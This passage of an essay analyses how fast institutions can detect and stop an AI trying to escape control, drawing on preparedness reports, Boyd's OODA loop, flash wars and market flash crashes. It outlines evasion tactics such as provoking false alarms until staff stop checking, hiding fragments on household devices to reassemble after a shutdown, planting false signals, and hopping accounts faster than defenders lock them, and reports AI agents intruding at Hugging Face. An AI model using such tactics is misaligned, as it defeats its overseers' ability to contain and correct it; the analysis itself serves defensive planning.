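Institutions can respond faster without full automation by making some decisions in advance. For example, the company can let the person on call take the accounts system offline without asking, which removes a level from the chain of approval. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, recommends that AI developers decide in advance who must alert whom, and that they hold regular drills. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends contingency plans for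 AI emergencies so that government can act faster. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

Somani and colleagues also found that nobody has set clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response, and that experts do not agree on the best warning signs. Drills alone cannot fill this gap, because a preset response needs a signal to start it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* suggests borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the signs that would precede an attack and then watch for documented cases of each. Agreeing on such a list takes time, but it happens before an emergency and so does not delay the response.

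### What false alarms cost

Suppose a company's AI agents perform 10,000 harmless actions a day and its monitoring wrongly flags one in a thousand of them. That makes ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If there is one real attack each year, fewer than one alarm in 3,600 is genuine.

Whether to let an alarm trigger an automatic response depends on what each mistake costs. Let *f* be the number of false triggers a year and *K* the cost of each. Let *a* be the number of real attacks a year, *L* the loss if one succeeds, and *g* the amount by which the automatic response lowers an attack's chance of success. The response is worth having if

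*a* × *g* × *L* > *f* × *K*.

In the earlier example with a two-hour reaction delay, an AI at a hundred times human speed succeeded about 26% of the time. Closing the route as soon as somebody notices would cut this to 17%, so *g* is about 0.09. With one real attack every ten years and one false trigger a month, the response is worthwhile if a successful attack would cost more than about 1,300 times as much as a false trigger. Against an attacker at human speed, *g* is only about 0.014, and that ratio would have to exceed 8,000. A company that rightly rejected automatic responses when its attackers were people may therefore need to reconsider if they are AIs.

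The calculation also favours narrow responses, because mistakes do less harm. Someone whose account is locked by mistake may only have to make a phone call. Cutting off a country's electricity to stop an AI would disrupt its hospitals, water and food supply. Gruetzemacher thinks such shutdowns generally shouldn't be triggered automatically. He wants them to require very high confidence and approval at the highest political level, though he concedes that reaching such confidence may be slow. If the AI has already damaged people's ability to respond, he thinks an automatic trigger with an extreme threshold might still be useful.

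He also suggests lowering *K* directly. A shutdown does less harm if hospitals have backup power and governments have food reserves. Officials who know this are more likely to order one in time, so these preparations shorten the response window.

### Why people override their own alarms

People tend to switch off alarms that are often false. The oil rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers. Its chief electronics technician later told investigators that the general alarm had been set not to sound automatically because managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. Companies make a similar choice when they leave stolen passwords in use because changing them would interrupt work.

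Incentives explain much of the delay. Stopping an AI system immediately hurts the people who have the power to stop it, and nobody gets credit for an accident that never happens. A company that pauses its AI agents for a day also loses work to rivals that do not. Voluntary schemes are especially vulnerable to these pressures, because a company that sets its own trigger for stopping can also move it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

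An AI could exploit the habit by setting off harmless alarms until staff raise the alarm threshold or stop checking. Staff would then take longer to respond to a later, real attempt.

People should be able to override alarms, since Petrov was right to distrust his screen. A good rule might let one person stop a system but require two to keep it running after an alarm, including one from outside the team that depends on the system. The outside person needs time to look at the evidence, so the rule works best if the system stays paused while they do.

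### Restarting what people have stopped

After people stop something, they have to decide when to restart it, which can be harder than deciding to stop it. Part of the difficulty is physical, as it was for the operators of the Iberian grid. Computers are much easier to restart, but an AI that was running on them may start again too.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI from removing it. If officials reconnect the networks before removing the AI, the danger returns to roughly its earlier level. He describes an AI that hides parts of itself on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles them once the emergency measures end. The reassembled AI would also have information about how its first attempt failed. The shutdown would then have only delayed a second attempt, though for a long time.

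He proposes restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete. The surest method is to keep the networks off or replace the equipment, but he thinks this is unlikely unless the damage had been close to existential. Pressure to restart grows with every day of lost business, while evidence that nothing is hiding in the systems may never be conclusive. An AI that could wait without losing anything would have an advantage that doesn't depend on its speed.

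### Whether AI should decide the response

Preset rules act faster than people but with less judgement. An AI that watched for attacks and chose the response could in principle act quickly and judge well. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted something close to this, a way to quickly analyse AI systems and the threat they posed.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. They had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, along with 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. At one minute each, the messages and files alone would have taken 1,167 hours to read, or nearly 39 days for three people working ten hours a day. The researchers relied on AI agents to do most of the reading.

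One of those agents had taken part in the intrusion. The researchers do not believe it deceived them, but Axios reports that they cannot confirm this. An AI defender may share the flaws of the AI it guards against, especially if both are copies of one model, and it will then miss the attacks that matter most. Using a different company's model reduces this risk but does not remove it, because companies train their models in similar ways.

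The defender also needs enough freedom to act. EY, a consultancy, reports that commercial models could not consistently distinguish Hugging Face's authorised investigation from an attack, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, for some of the work. Gruetzemacher discusses a proposal for a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down and destroy a rogue AI, and observes that the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. Institutions that built one would be giving an AI a great deal of power before any rogue AI had gained it.

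The case for delegating to an AI is much stronger when the steps are small and reversible. If an AI wrongly pauses one agent or isolates one computer, the owner loses a few minutes and a person can undo the mistake. The AI could keep the system paused while people decide whether to do more and whether to restart it. Even this power needs a limit, because an attacker could otherwise shut down the company quickly by fooling the AI into pausing thousands of healthy systems at once.

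## What the OODA loop says about acting faster than an opponent

Speed lets an AI make more attempts before people respond. Military officers want to act faster than an opponent for another reason, which they usually explain with John Boyd's OODA loop. The slower side may respond to a situation that no longer exists.

### From dogfights to a theory of conflict

Boyd joined the US Air Force in 1951, flew briefly in Korea at the end of the war, and spent the next six years teaching and studying air combat. He later worked with the mathematician Thomas Christie on charts that compared how well different fighters could manoeuvre at each speed and altitude. The charts predicted a close contest between two prototype fighters, but one of them, the YF-16, won easily. Boyd attributed the win to how quickly the YF-16 could change from one manoeuvre to another, according to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*,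 a collection of his lectures with commentary (Brown and Osinga, 2025).

Boyd called such changes "fast transients" and extended the idea to all conflict in "Patterns of Conflict", the longest briefing in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, published as a book in 2018, two decades after his death. He argued that to win, a side should act at a faster tempo than its opponent or, better still, get inside the opponent's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. From the beginning, the theory was about confusion as well as speed, because the faster side looks ambiguous to an opponent who cannot update their picture of events fast enough.

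One of Boyd's first examples was the American F-86 fighter's success against the Soviet-built MiG-15 in Korea. Grant Hammond, who edited the book, puts the American kill ratio at 10 to 1 in Korea and closer to 1 to 1 in Vietnam. The Korean figure is disputed because it depends on which claimed kills one accepts. Boyd attributed the success to better training, a cockpit with a clearer view, and fast transients, but we can't tell from one war how much each contributed.

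The Vietnam figures suggest that training mattered a lot. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, notes that the Sparrow missile worked less than 12% of the time there, and that the US Navy's results improved greatly after it introduced realistic combat training in 1969. Training improves a pilot's judgement of what is happening at least as much as it improves reaction time. Korea illustrates Boyd's idea well but doesn't test it. Brown and Osinga, who admire Boyd, accept that he cherry-picked history to support patterns he had already seen in the air.

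### The four stages and why orientation is central

According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd used the phrase "OODA loop" from at least the mid-1970s but still described it as four steps in a row in 1989. He didn't draw his full diagram until 1995, for a four-slide briefing called "The Essence of Winning and Losing". Chet Richards, the colleague who turned the pencil draft into a computer graphic, recalls in *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) that he and Boyd argued most about the arrows inside the orientation box.

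At the company whose employees have received false emails, *observation* means taking in information, such as a complaint or the login records. *Orientation* means working out whether that information points to ordinary spam, a careless colleague or an attack. *Decision* means choosing a response, which Boyd also labelled "hypothesis" because the choice is a guess about what will work. *Action*, which he also labelled "test", means carrying out the response, which shows whether the guess was right. The results become new observations.

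Two more arrows, marked "implicit guidance and control", run from orientation, one to observation and one to action. People's expectations guide what they look for, so an administrator who suspects spam will check the mail server and may never open the login records. People can also act without stopping to decide. Armed Forces Journal's *Looped back in* compares this to a reflex. For example, an experienced administrator might lock a suspicious account on sight. People therefore don't have to finish one stage before starting the next.

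Boyd put orientation at the centre because it shapes the other three stages. The diagram, which Air University's *Errata* reprints in full, divides orientation into five parts: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and analysis and synthesis. The first three change slowly or not at all, so much of people's orientation is already formed when a crisis begins.

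General Motors is an example of good observation with poor orientation. The company opened a joint plant with Toyota in 1984 and could watch its rival's methods every day, but didn't take the lessons seriously for 15 years, according to a radio report cited by Richards and Rivera in *The OODA Loop and Lean*. Boyd wrote in the margin of a book that managers who had just toured the plant had "mental images that could neither appreciate nor cope with what's really going on". An institution facing an AI could have the same trouble if its staff believe that AI systems don't attack people, because they would misread even a faster alert.

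### More moves and stale responses

Boyd's followers often make two claims at once. The first is that the faster side gets more moves. Dividing the response window by the time per attempt measures this advantage. Richards and Rivera give the example of Yamaha, which tried to overtake Honda as the world's largest motorcycle maker in 1981. Honda introduced 113 new models in 18 months against Yamaha's 37, and Yamaha gave up.

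The other claim is that the slower side's responses fail because the situation has changed by the time they arrive. Lind (1980) explains this most clearly in *Defining Maneuver Warfare for the Marine Corps*. He argues that by the time the slower side reacts to one action, the faster side is already taking a later one, and that the gap widens with every cycle until the slower side realises that nothing it does has any effect. Lind's example, like Yudkowsky's, is the fall of France in 1940.

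Either claim can be true without the other. A program that guesses passwords for one account may make thousands of guesses, but locking the account at any point will stop it. A burglar who escapes through the back window makes only one move, but that move can make it useless for the police to break down the front door.

Suppose an AI has stolen a password and logs in to an employee's account, A, at 09:00. The company's only security team needs three hours to deal with each account: one hour to notice the problem, one and a half to decide what to do, and half an hour to lock the account. If the AI had only one account and lost it, it would lose access. But it can use each account to set up another in two hours, and can do so three times before it runs out of ways to create them.

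| Account | AI starts using it | AI moves on | Company locks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | One hour too late |
| B | 11:00 | 13:00 | 15:00 | Two hours too late |
| C | 13:00 | 15:00 | 18:00 | Three hours too late |
| D | 15:00 | Cannot move | 21:00 | AI locked out |

The team locks the first three accounts after the AI has left them, even though every lock works and none takes longer than planned. It falls another hour behind with each one because it spends three hours on an account that the AI uses for two. Although the company closed route A in three hours, its effective response window is 12 hours. If the AI makes an attempt on the accounts system every 10.6 minutes, as in the earlier example, it completes 67 attempts instead of 16. A separate team for each account would keep the delay at one hour and cut the window to nine hours.

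An intruder that needed four hours to set up account B would have been locked out at noon. The benefit of speed therefore comes as a jump, whereas in the earlier count of attempts the gains shrank steadily. The window stays the same length until the AI can move faster than the company can respond, and then it becomes four times as long. If every new account needs a manager's approval that takes a day, the window never lengthens, however fast the AI thinks.

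The company could take the whole accounts system offline at noon without knowing which account the AI was using, but managers may not want to do that until the narrow fix has failed. In a real case, OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face also changed route after a fix.

### Critics and advocates of faster loops

Critics have attacked Boyd's theory as well as its use in planning for AI. According to Brown and Osinga, the British officer J. P. Storr objected that real armies have no single OODA loop, because many people at different levels make decisions at the same time. They reply that Boyd knew this and expected junior units to run faster cycles within the slower rhythm of their headquarters. The company's mail filter, help desk and managers also work at different speeds.

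Brown and Osinga think that rapid cycling describes only the tactical level well. In larger contests, Boyd cared more about whether each side could adapt. Even in small ones, he wanted the tempo to vary, because an opponent can learn a steady rhythm. In the example, a company that noticed the AI moving every two hours could stop following it and guard the places it might go next.

In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Daniels (2021) warns military planners against measuring AI's usefulness mainly by speed. A force that tries to "outpace" an enemy's loop may wrongly assume that the enemy makes decisions the same way. It may also go through its own loop so fast that its actions no longer relate to what the enemy is doing, when it would do better to wait for the moment of greatest advantage. In a large organisation with many linked loops, fast action can also spread the effects of one bad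 report before anyone corrects it.

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that AI cannot reliably replace human judgement in war, or even support it, because observations mean little without the context that orientation gives them. In his view, automation helps when the information is good and the judgement fairly predictable, but in war often neither condition holds. He also doubts that limiting AI to tactical decisions would keep its effects small, because small disputes can have strategic consequences.

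Johnson's argument is theoretical and concerns much weaker systems than those of late 2026, so some of his claims about what machines can't do may already be out of date. But his point that orientation matters would hold even if machines were good at it. Under Boyd's theory, an AI that understood its human opponents well would be more dangerous than one that was only fast, because it could choose moves that they would misread.

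White (2026), in an essay for the US Army War College, argues that armed forces are already dismantling the loop. First, machines combine observation and orientation into one picture, as the F-35 fighter does on its pilot's visor. Then they forecast what the enemy will do. Finally, a forecast that passes a set level of confidence triggers action without a human decision. White calls this "predict-act" and thinks it trades the loop's ability to correct itself for speed. He says some air defences already work this way, including the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome.

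A predict-act system is a kind of preset response triggered by a forecast instead of an event. It can therefore act before harm occurs, but a wrong forecast can make it act when no harm was coming. White worries particularly about enemies who feed it false signals and about events unlike anything in its training data.

Michael Raska, a defence scholar in Singapore, sets out the case for speed in RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025). He writes that Ukrainian forces use AI to search drone footage in seconds, a task that might take a person hours, and can often strike before Russian forces respond. He expects machines to handle threats such as hypersonic missiles under preset rules, because people could not decide in time. The argument is strongest for missile defence, because the decision is narrow and useless if it comes late.

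Three months later, Raska's own policy note was mostly a warning. He describes the machine-speed loop as still largely theoretical, and predicts that systems that leave orientation to opaque algorithms will work well in controlled conditions but fail when an enemy surprises or deceives them. He also expects a "digital fog of war", in which commanders can't tell why their systems reached a conclusion or whether the sources behind it were reliable. He and the critics therefore disagree less than the phrase "Super-OODA loop" suggests.

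### When speed harms the faster side

A fast thinker can use its speed to think longer about each step, so it does not have to be hasty. Speed is more likely to harm it when it acts without information that only the outside world can supply.

Suppose an AI needs five correct decisions in a row to take over a network. If it acts on the first information it finds, each decision has a 70% chance of being right, and it gets all five right only 17% of the time. If taking ten minutes to check a second source before each decision raises that chance to 95%, the AI gets all five right 77% of the time. The 50-minute delay is worthwhile unless the response window is shorter than that. Defenders can exploit an intruder's haste by planting false passwords or fake files.

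A fast system can also repeat a mistake many times before it or anyone else detects it. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of repeated submissions, models with hundreds of tries left often kept submitting much the same wrong answer. In Boyd's terms, they went round the loop without changing their orientation. Richards and Rivera quote his 1988 definition of agility as the ability to move from one orientation to another, and a system that quickly repeats itself does not meet that definition.

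The third danger is acting again before the results of the last action are in. Somebody in an unfamiliar shower turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further and gets scalded when the hot water arrives. If an AI sends an email every minute and replies take ten minutes, it sends ten emails before it can learn anything from the first. It therefore risks alerting somebody with each of the ten emails instead of just one.

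Acting too fast can also hurt defenders. A company that locks accounts faster than it can check the effect may shut out its own security team and never discover that the AI has moved.

### Two fast sides and the risk of a flash war

If both sides automate their responses, each system's action can trigger a response from the other before people on either side understand what is happening. Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war", after the flash crashes of financial markets.

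In a simple model of two systems exchanging fire, their rules for responding determine whether the conflict grows, while their speed determines whether people have time to stop it. Suppose each system answers with 20% more force than it has just met. After 20 exchanges, the force is 38 times what it was at the start. This takes 20 seconds if each exchange takes a second. If officers spend an hour on each exchange, it takes 20 hours, and somebody has time to telephone the other side. If each system instead answers with 20% less force, the fighting shrinks to about 1% of its original level after 20 exchanges, at either speed.

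There is little direct evidence about how real systems would behave. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND, which found that widespread AI and autonomous systems could lead to inadvertent escalation. Decisions at machine speed made the crisis escalate faster and weakened deterrence, and the machines were worse than people at responding to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. Planners can use a wargame to find dangers they had missed, but not to estimate how likely those dangers are, because the outcome depends on the scenario and on how the designers expect machines to behave.

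White presents his version, in which a faulty sensor or a planted signal starts a war between two nuclear-armed states, as hypothetical, and supports it by comparing it to the market crash of May 2010. No known war has started this way. The automatic defences now in service offer little reassurance, because they mostly shoot down incoming weapons, and the other side's systems have much less to respond to when that happens than when its own forces are struck.

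If an AI seeking power could plant the false signal, it might start a fight between the two sides without being one of them. The fight might keep the people who could stop the AI busy, as a blackout might.

White proposes that automatic systems should wait or take only defensive steps when they are uncertain, and that commanders should demand near-certainty before any automatic action in an ambiguous crisis. Restraint by one side may be enough to stop escalation. If one system answers with 20% more force and the other with 20% less, each pair of responses multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, so the conflict slowly dies down. A government may still hesitate to adopt such a rule, because an enemy that learned of it could strike first and expect a weak reply.

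## Flash crashes and trading losses at machine speed

For almost two decades, trading programs have acted faster than their supervisors could respond, and exchanges record the programs' activity to within a fraction of a second. The best-documented cases are the crash of 6 May 2010, which took minutes, and a software fault that cost the brokerage firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Researchers have also found thousands of smaller price jumps that ended before anyone could have noticed them.

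### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. Their staff released preliminary findings after 12 days and full findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The crash began in the E-mini, a Chicago futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The table gives the main events from the joint findings, in New York time.

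| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 14:41 to 14:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, begin to sell, and the price falls about 3% |
| 14:45:13 to 14:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 14:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's system automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
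| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 14:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| About 15:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund had set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders run programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. As these traders passed the contracts back and forth, the volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas a sale of the same size earlier that year had taken more than five hours. In the 14 seconds before the pause, the high-frequency traders handled about 1,900 contracts a second but bought only about 200 more in total than they sold.

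The exchange had set the pause to start automatically whenever the next trades would push the price beyond a certain range. It lasted five seconds, which is long enough for a person to react but not for managers to confer. According to the joint findings, selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the pause. The pause may have helped, but we can't tell from a single case how much further the price would have fallen without it.

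The pause applied only to the futures, and shares kept falling. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, which protected each firm but left few buyers when they all stopped at about the same time. Some sell orders were then matched with placeholder offers to buy that nobody had expected to be used, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. The market-wide halt was not triggered, because the rules then in force required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index to trigger it after 14:30. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports that the Dow fell 900 points in less than five minutes and recovered most of that in the next 15 minutes.

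Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as errors, according to PLANADVISER's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They cancelled only trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those just before the crash, so someone who sold at half price still bore the loss.

### Disputes over the cause

The joint findings treat the fund's order as the trigger, but the market data company Nanex rejected this. According to Golub and colleagues' summary of Nanex's analysis, the fund's program waited for buyers instead of pushing the price down, and did most of its selling after the market had reached its lowest point. Nanex blamed delays in price data and floods of quotes. The joint findings partly agree with Nanex on the timing, since they show that the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause. The two accounts disagree about whether those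 sales started the fall.

Kirilenko and other economists who studied the exchange's trading records concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. In 2015, US prosecutors accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash. Sarao used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to make other traders think that many people wanted to sell. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. But he had switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so his spoofing was at most one cause among several.

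In every account of the crash, the worst of the fall was too fast for people to manage. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because a limit on large orders would help if the fund was to blame but would do nothing about slow price data.

Sarao's conduct is also the closest thing in this history to a deliberate, repeated attempt. He spoofed on many days over several years, adjusted his methods, and kept trading for almost five years after the crash. The exchange could pause trading within seconds when prices fell, but the authorities took years to identify him and stop him.

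### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody tested the function again.

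In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth the switch turned on Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders that Knight had already filled.

From about 08:01, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had about 89 minutes to act before trading opened at 09:30, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived.

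Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each had come from. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Further orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too.

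In Boyd's terms, they had observed the problem but misread it. They seem to have suspected the newest code, which is usually sensible, but acting quickly on that suspicion made the fault worse. Disconnecting the router would have worked even without a diagnosis.

The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to exchanges, which produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. That averaged nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order and about 1,480 trades a second.

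| Length of the human response | Trades completed at the average rate |
|---|---|
| A simple reaction, a quarter of a second | 370 |
| Reading a short email, 10 seconds | 14,800 |
| A one-minute phone call | 89,000 |
| The whole incident, 45 minutes | 4 million |

None of these trades was an effective retry, because the software had no goal it was failing to reach and learned nothing between the first order and the four-millionth.

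Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the positions built up, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight ended with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If these positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Even if they grew ten times more slowly in the first minutes, they would have passed it within about eight seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the positions' combined value, so an automatic stop at the limit might have kept the loss to around $140,000 instead of $460 million.

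The SEC had required brokers to have automatic controls of this kind since July 2011, under a rule it adopted six months after the flash crash. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. Managers corrected that system but did not ask whether others could send mistaken orders. Carlsmith hopes that people will learn from early failures, but this depends on their looking for similar faults in other systems as well as fixing the one that failed. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

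Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six of the 154 stocks. The firm needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a rival the next year. Most of the damage to Knight was therefore permanent, even though the stocks' prices soon recovered.

### Price jumps shorter than a human reaction

Smaller crashes are common. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson et al., 2013) searched price records from several US exchanges from 2006 to 2011. An earlier version appeared in 2012 as *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao et al.). The study counted a fall as an ultrafast event if a share's price moved down at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds, and it applied the same thresholds to upward spikes.

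The researchers found 18,520 events, more than ten per trading day. Very short events were the most common, and about ten times as many lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000. In such an event, the price stopped moving before anyone could respond.

The paper's main claim is that the events change in character at about the speed of human reactions. The sizes of events lasting over a second fit a power law, with larger moves rarer in a regular way. The fit breaks down when crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds are included. Johnson and colleagues note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. They infer that people help to set prices during longer events and that machines act alone during shorter ones. They suggest that the limit is lower for crashes because most traders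 own shares, so a fall alarms them more than a rise.

Their model explains the change by crowding. Traders choose strategies by looking at the last *m* price movements, which gives 2^(*m*+1) different strategies in the model. The key ratio is

*η* = 2^(*m*+1)/*N*,

where *N* is the number of traders. With *m* = 3 there are 16 strategies. Ten traders can mostly use different ones, but among 100 traders about six share each strategy and tend to buy or sell together. Programs that act within milliseconds have to be simple, so they use a short price history, *m* is small and crowding is likely. When *η* is below 1, price swings grow in proportion to *N*, and when it is above 1 they grow roughly with the square root of *N*. Four times as many traders would thus make the swings four times as large in a crowded market and about twice as large in an uncrowded one.

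This is a plausible mechanism, but the price records do not identify the traders. Johnson and colleagues accept that other explanations might fit and that telling them apart may require data on traders' identities.

Golub and colleagues offered one such explanation after studying 5,140 events from four volatile months. About 68% began with a type of order called an intermarket sweep. US rules normally make an exchange pass an order on if another exchange has a better price. A trader who uses a sweep order takes over that duty, but only has to match the best offer on each of the other exchanges. The rest of the order can trade at worse and worse prices on one exchange while better ones remain elsewhere. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, 57 of them marked as sweeps, and then returned to their earlier price. Golub and colleagues blame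 the rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. Johnson and colleagues had argued that a faulty rule about crashes could not be the cause, because spikes were just as common. But traders can use sweeps to buy as well as to sell, so that argument does not rule them out.

*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) examined 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single large order moved the price by at least 0.5%. A person can place such an order, so the researchers concluded that their results did not support a machine-only phase of trading. Their data had a serious weakness, because the times were accurate only to one second and the events lasted at most 1.5 seconds.

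*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) avoids that weakness by using newer data on 100 heavily traded US shares, with times recorded to the millisecond in 2014 and the nanosecond in 2021. It reports 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 were in American Airlines shares on one day, during a struggle between small investors and funds that had bet against certain companies. The gap between buying and selling prices typically widened before an event. Henrichs and colleagues think that traders cancel their offers, leaving gaps, and that an ordinary order then pushes the price across them, though they do not exclude other causes. A person or a program could take either step.

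The critics have the better case on causes. An event's duration shows how fast the exchange carried out the trades, not how long anyone thought beforehand. Someone who spends all morning deciding to sell can still cause a crash that lasts 50 milliseconds. The count of 18,520 shows how often prices moved too fast for people to intervene, but it is weak evidence that machines had begun to behave differently.

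### Halts and price bands since 2010

US exchanges introduced their first new safeguard about five weeks after the flash crash. According to PLANADVISER, trading in an S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes if its price rose or fell 10% within five minutes. This rule could act only after trades at bad prices had happened, and in April 2013 exchanges began replacing it with price bands, which prevent most such trades. For most large companies, during most of the day, traders cannot buy or sell a share at more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

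The market-wide halt also became more sensitive. Unless it is late in the day, trading now stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again when the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market.

The bands worked poorly on 24 August 2015, when they caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, mostly soon after the opening. Many of the funds held baskets of shares. With some of those shares paused, traders could not tell what the baskets were worth, and some funds sold for far less than the shares they held. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the bands allowed trades in Berkshire Hathaway's main shares at about $185, when the price had been above $600,000. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

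The market-wide halt stopped US trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 still closed 7.6% down on the first of those days and 12% down on the third, so the halts didn't end the selling. In April 2025, the index fell 10.5% over two days without triggering a halt, because neither day's fall reached 7%.

China's automatic trading halts may have made price falls worse. The scheme took effect on 4 January 2016, pausing trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market after a 7% fall. The market closed early that day and again on 7 January, when the session lasted about half an hour, including the pause. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them. Regulators suspended the scheme on the evening of 7 January.

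Short pauses that affect only some kinds of trading cause less disruption. In December 2018, the Chicago exchange's system paused trading in stock futures several times for ten seconds each. During these pauses, it still accepted orders with a price limit but rejected orders to trade at any price. The exchange said this let more traders enter the market and prevented harder falls, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). The exchange was judging its own system, but its explanation fits what happened in 2010. Outside US trading hours, a move of more than 3.5% within an hour now pauses S&P 500 futures for two minutes, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

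Most of the recent evidence comes from South Korea. Its exchange's first measure is a "sidecar", which suspends program trading for five minutes but lets other trading continue. A sell-side sidecar starts when the main futures index has been down at least 5% for a minute, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). If the KOSPI, the main share index, falls more than 8% for over a minute, all trading in its shares stops for 20 minutes, and a ten-minute auction then sets a single price for each share. A 15% fall triggers the same halt again, and a 20% fall closes the market, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

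By 26 June 2026, the exchange had halted KOSPI trading 11 times in its history, including five times that year, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). The year's tenth halt came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

The index did not always recover after a halt. On 9 March, it fell to about 5,096, which triggered a halt, and then recovered about 3% to close 5.96% down on the day, according to The Financial News' *KOSPI holds the 5,200 level despite circuit breaker...KOSDAQ closes at 1,100* (2026). On 28 July, it was down 8.04% at about the time of the halt and fell another 3% afterwards. Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026) reports a closing loss of 10.84%. The next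 day, the exchange suspended program trading at about 10:55 and had to halt the whole market at 12:31.

Investors in July were selling because they doubted that spending on AI would pay off and feared competition from China, and a 20-minute halt did not resolve either concern. There was no comparable reason for the programs that traded contracts with one another in May 2010 to keep selling once buyers returned.

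### How far the comparison with an AI goes

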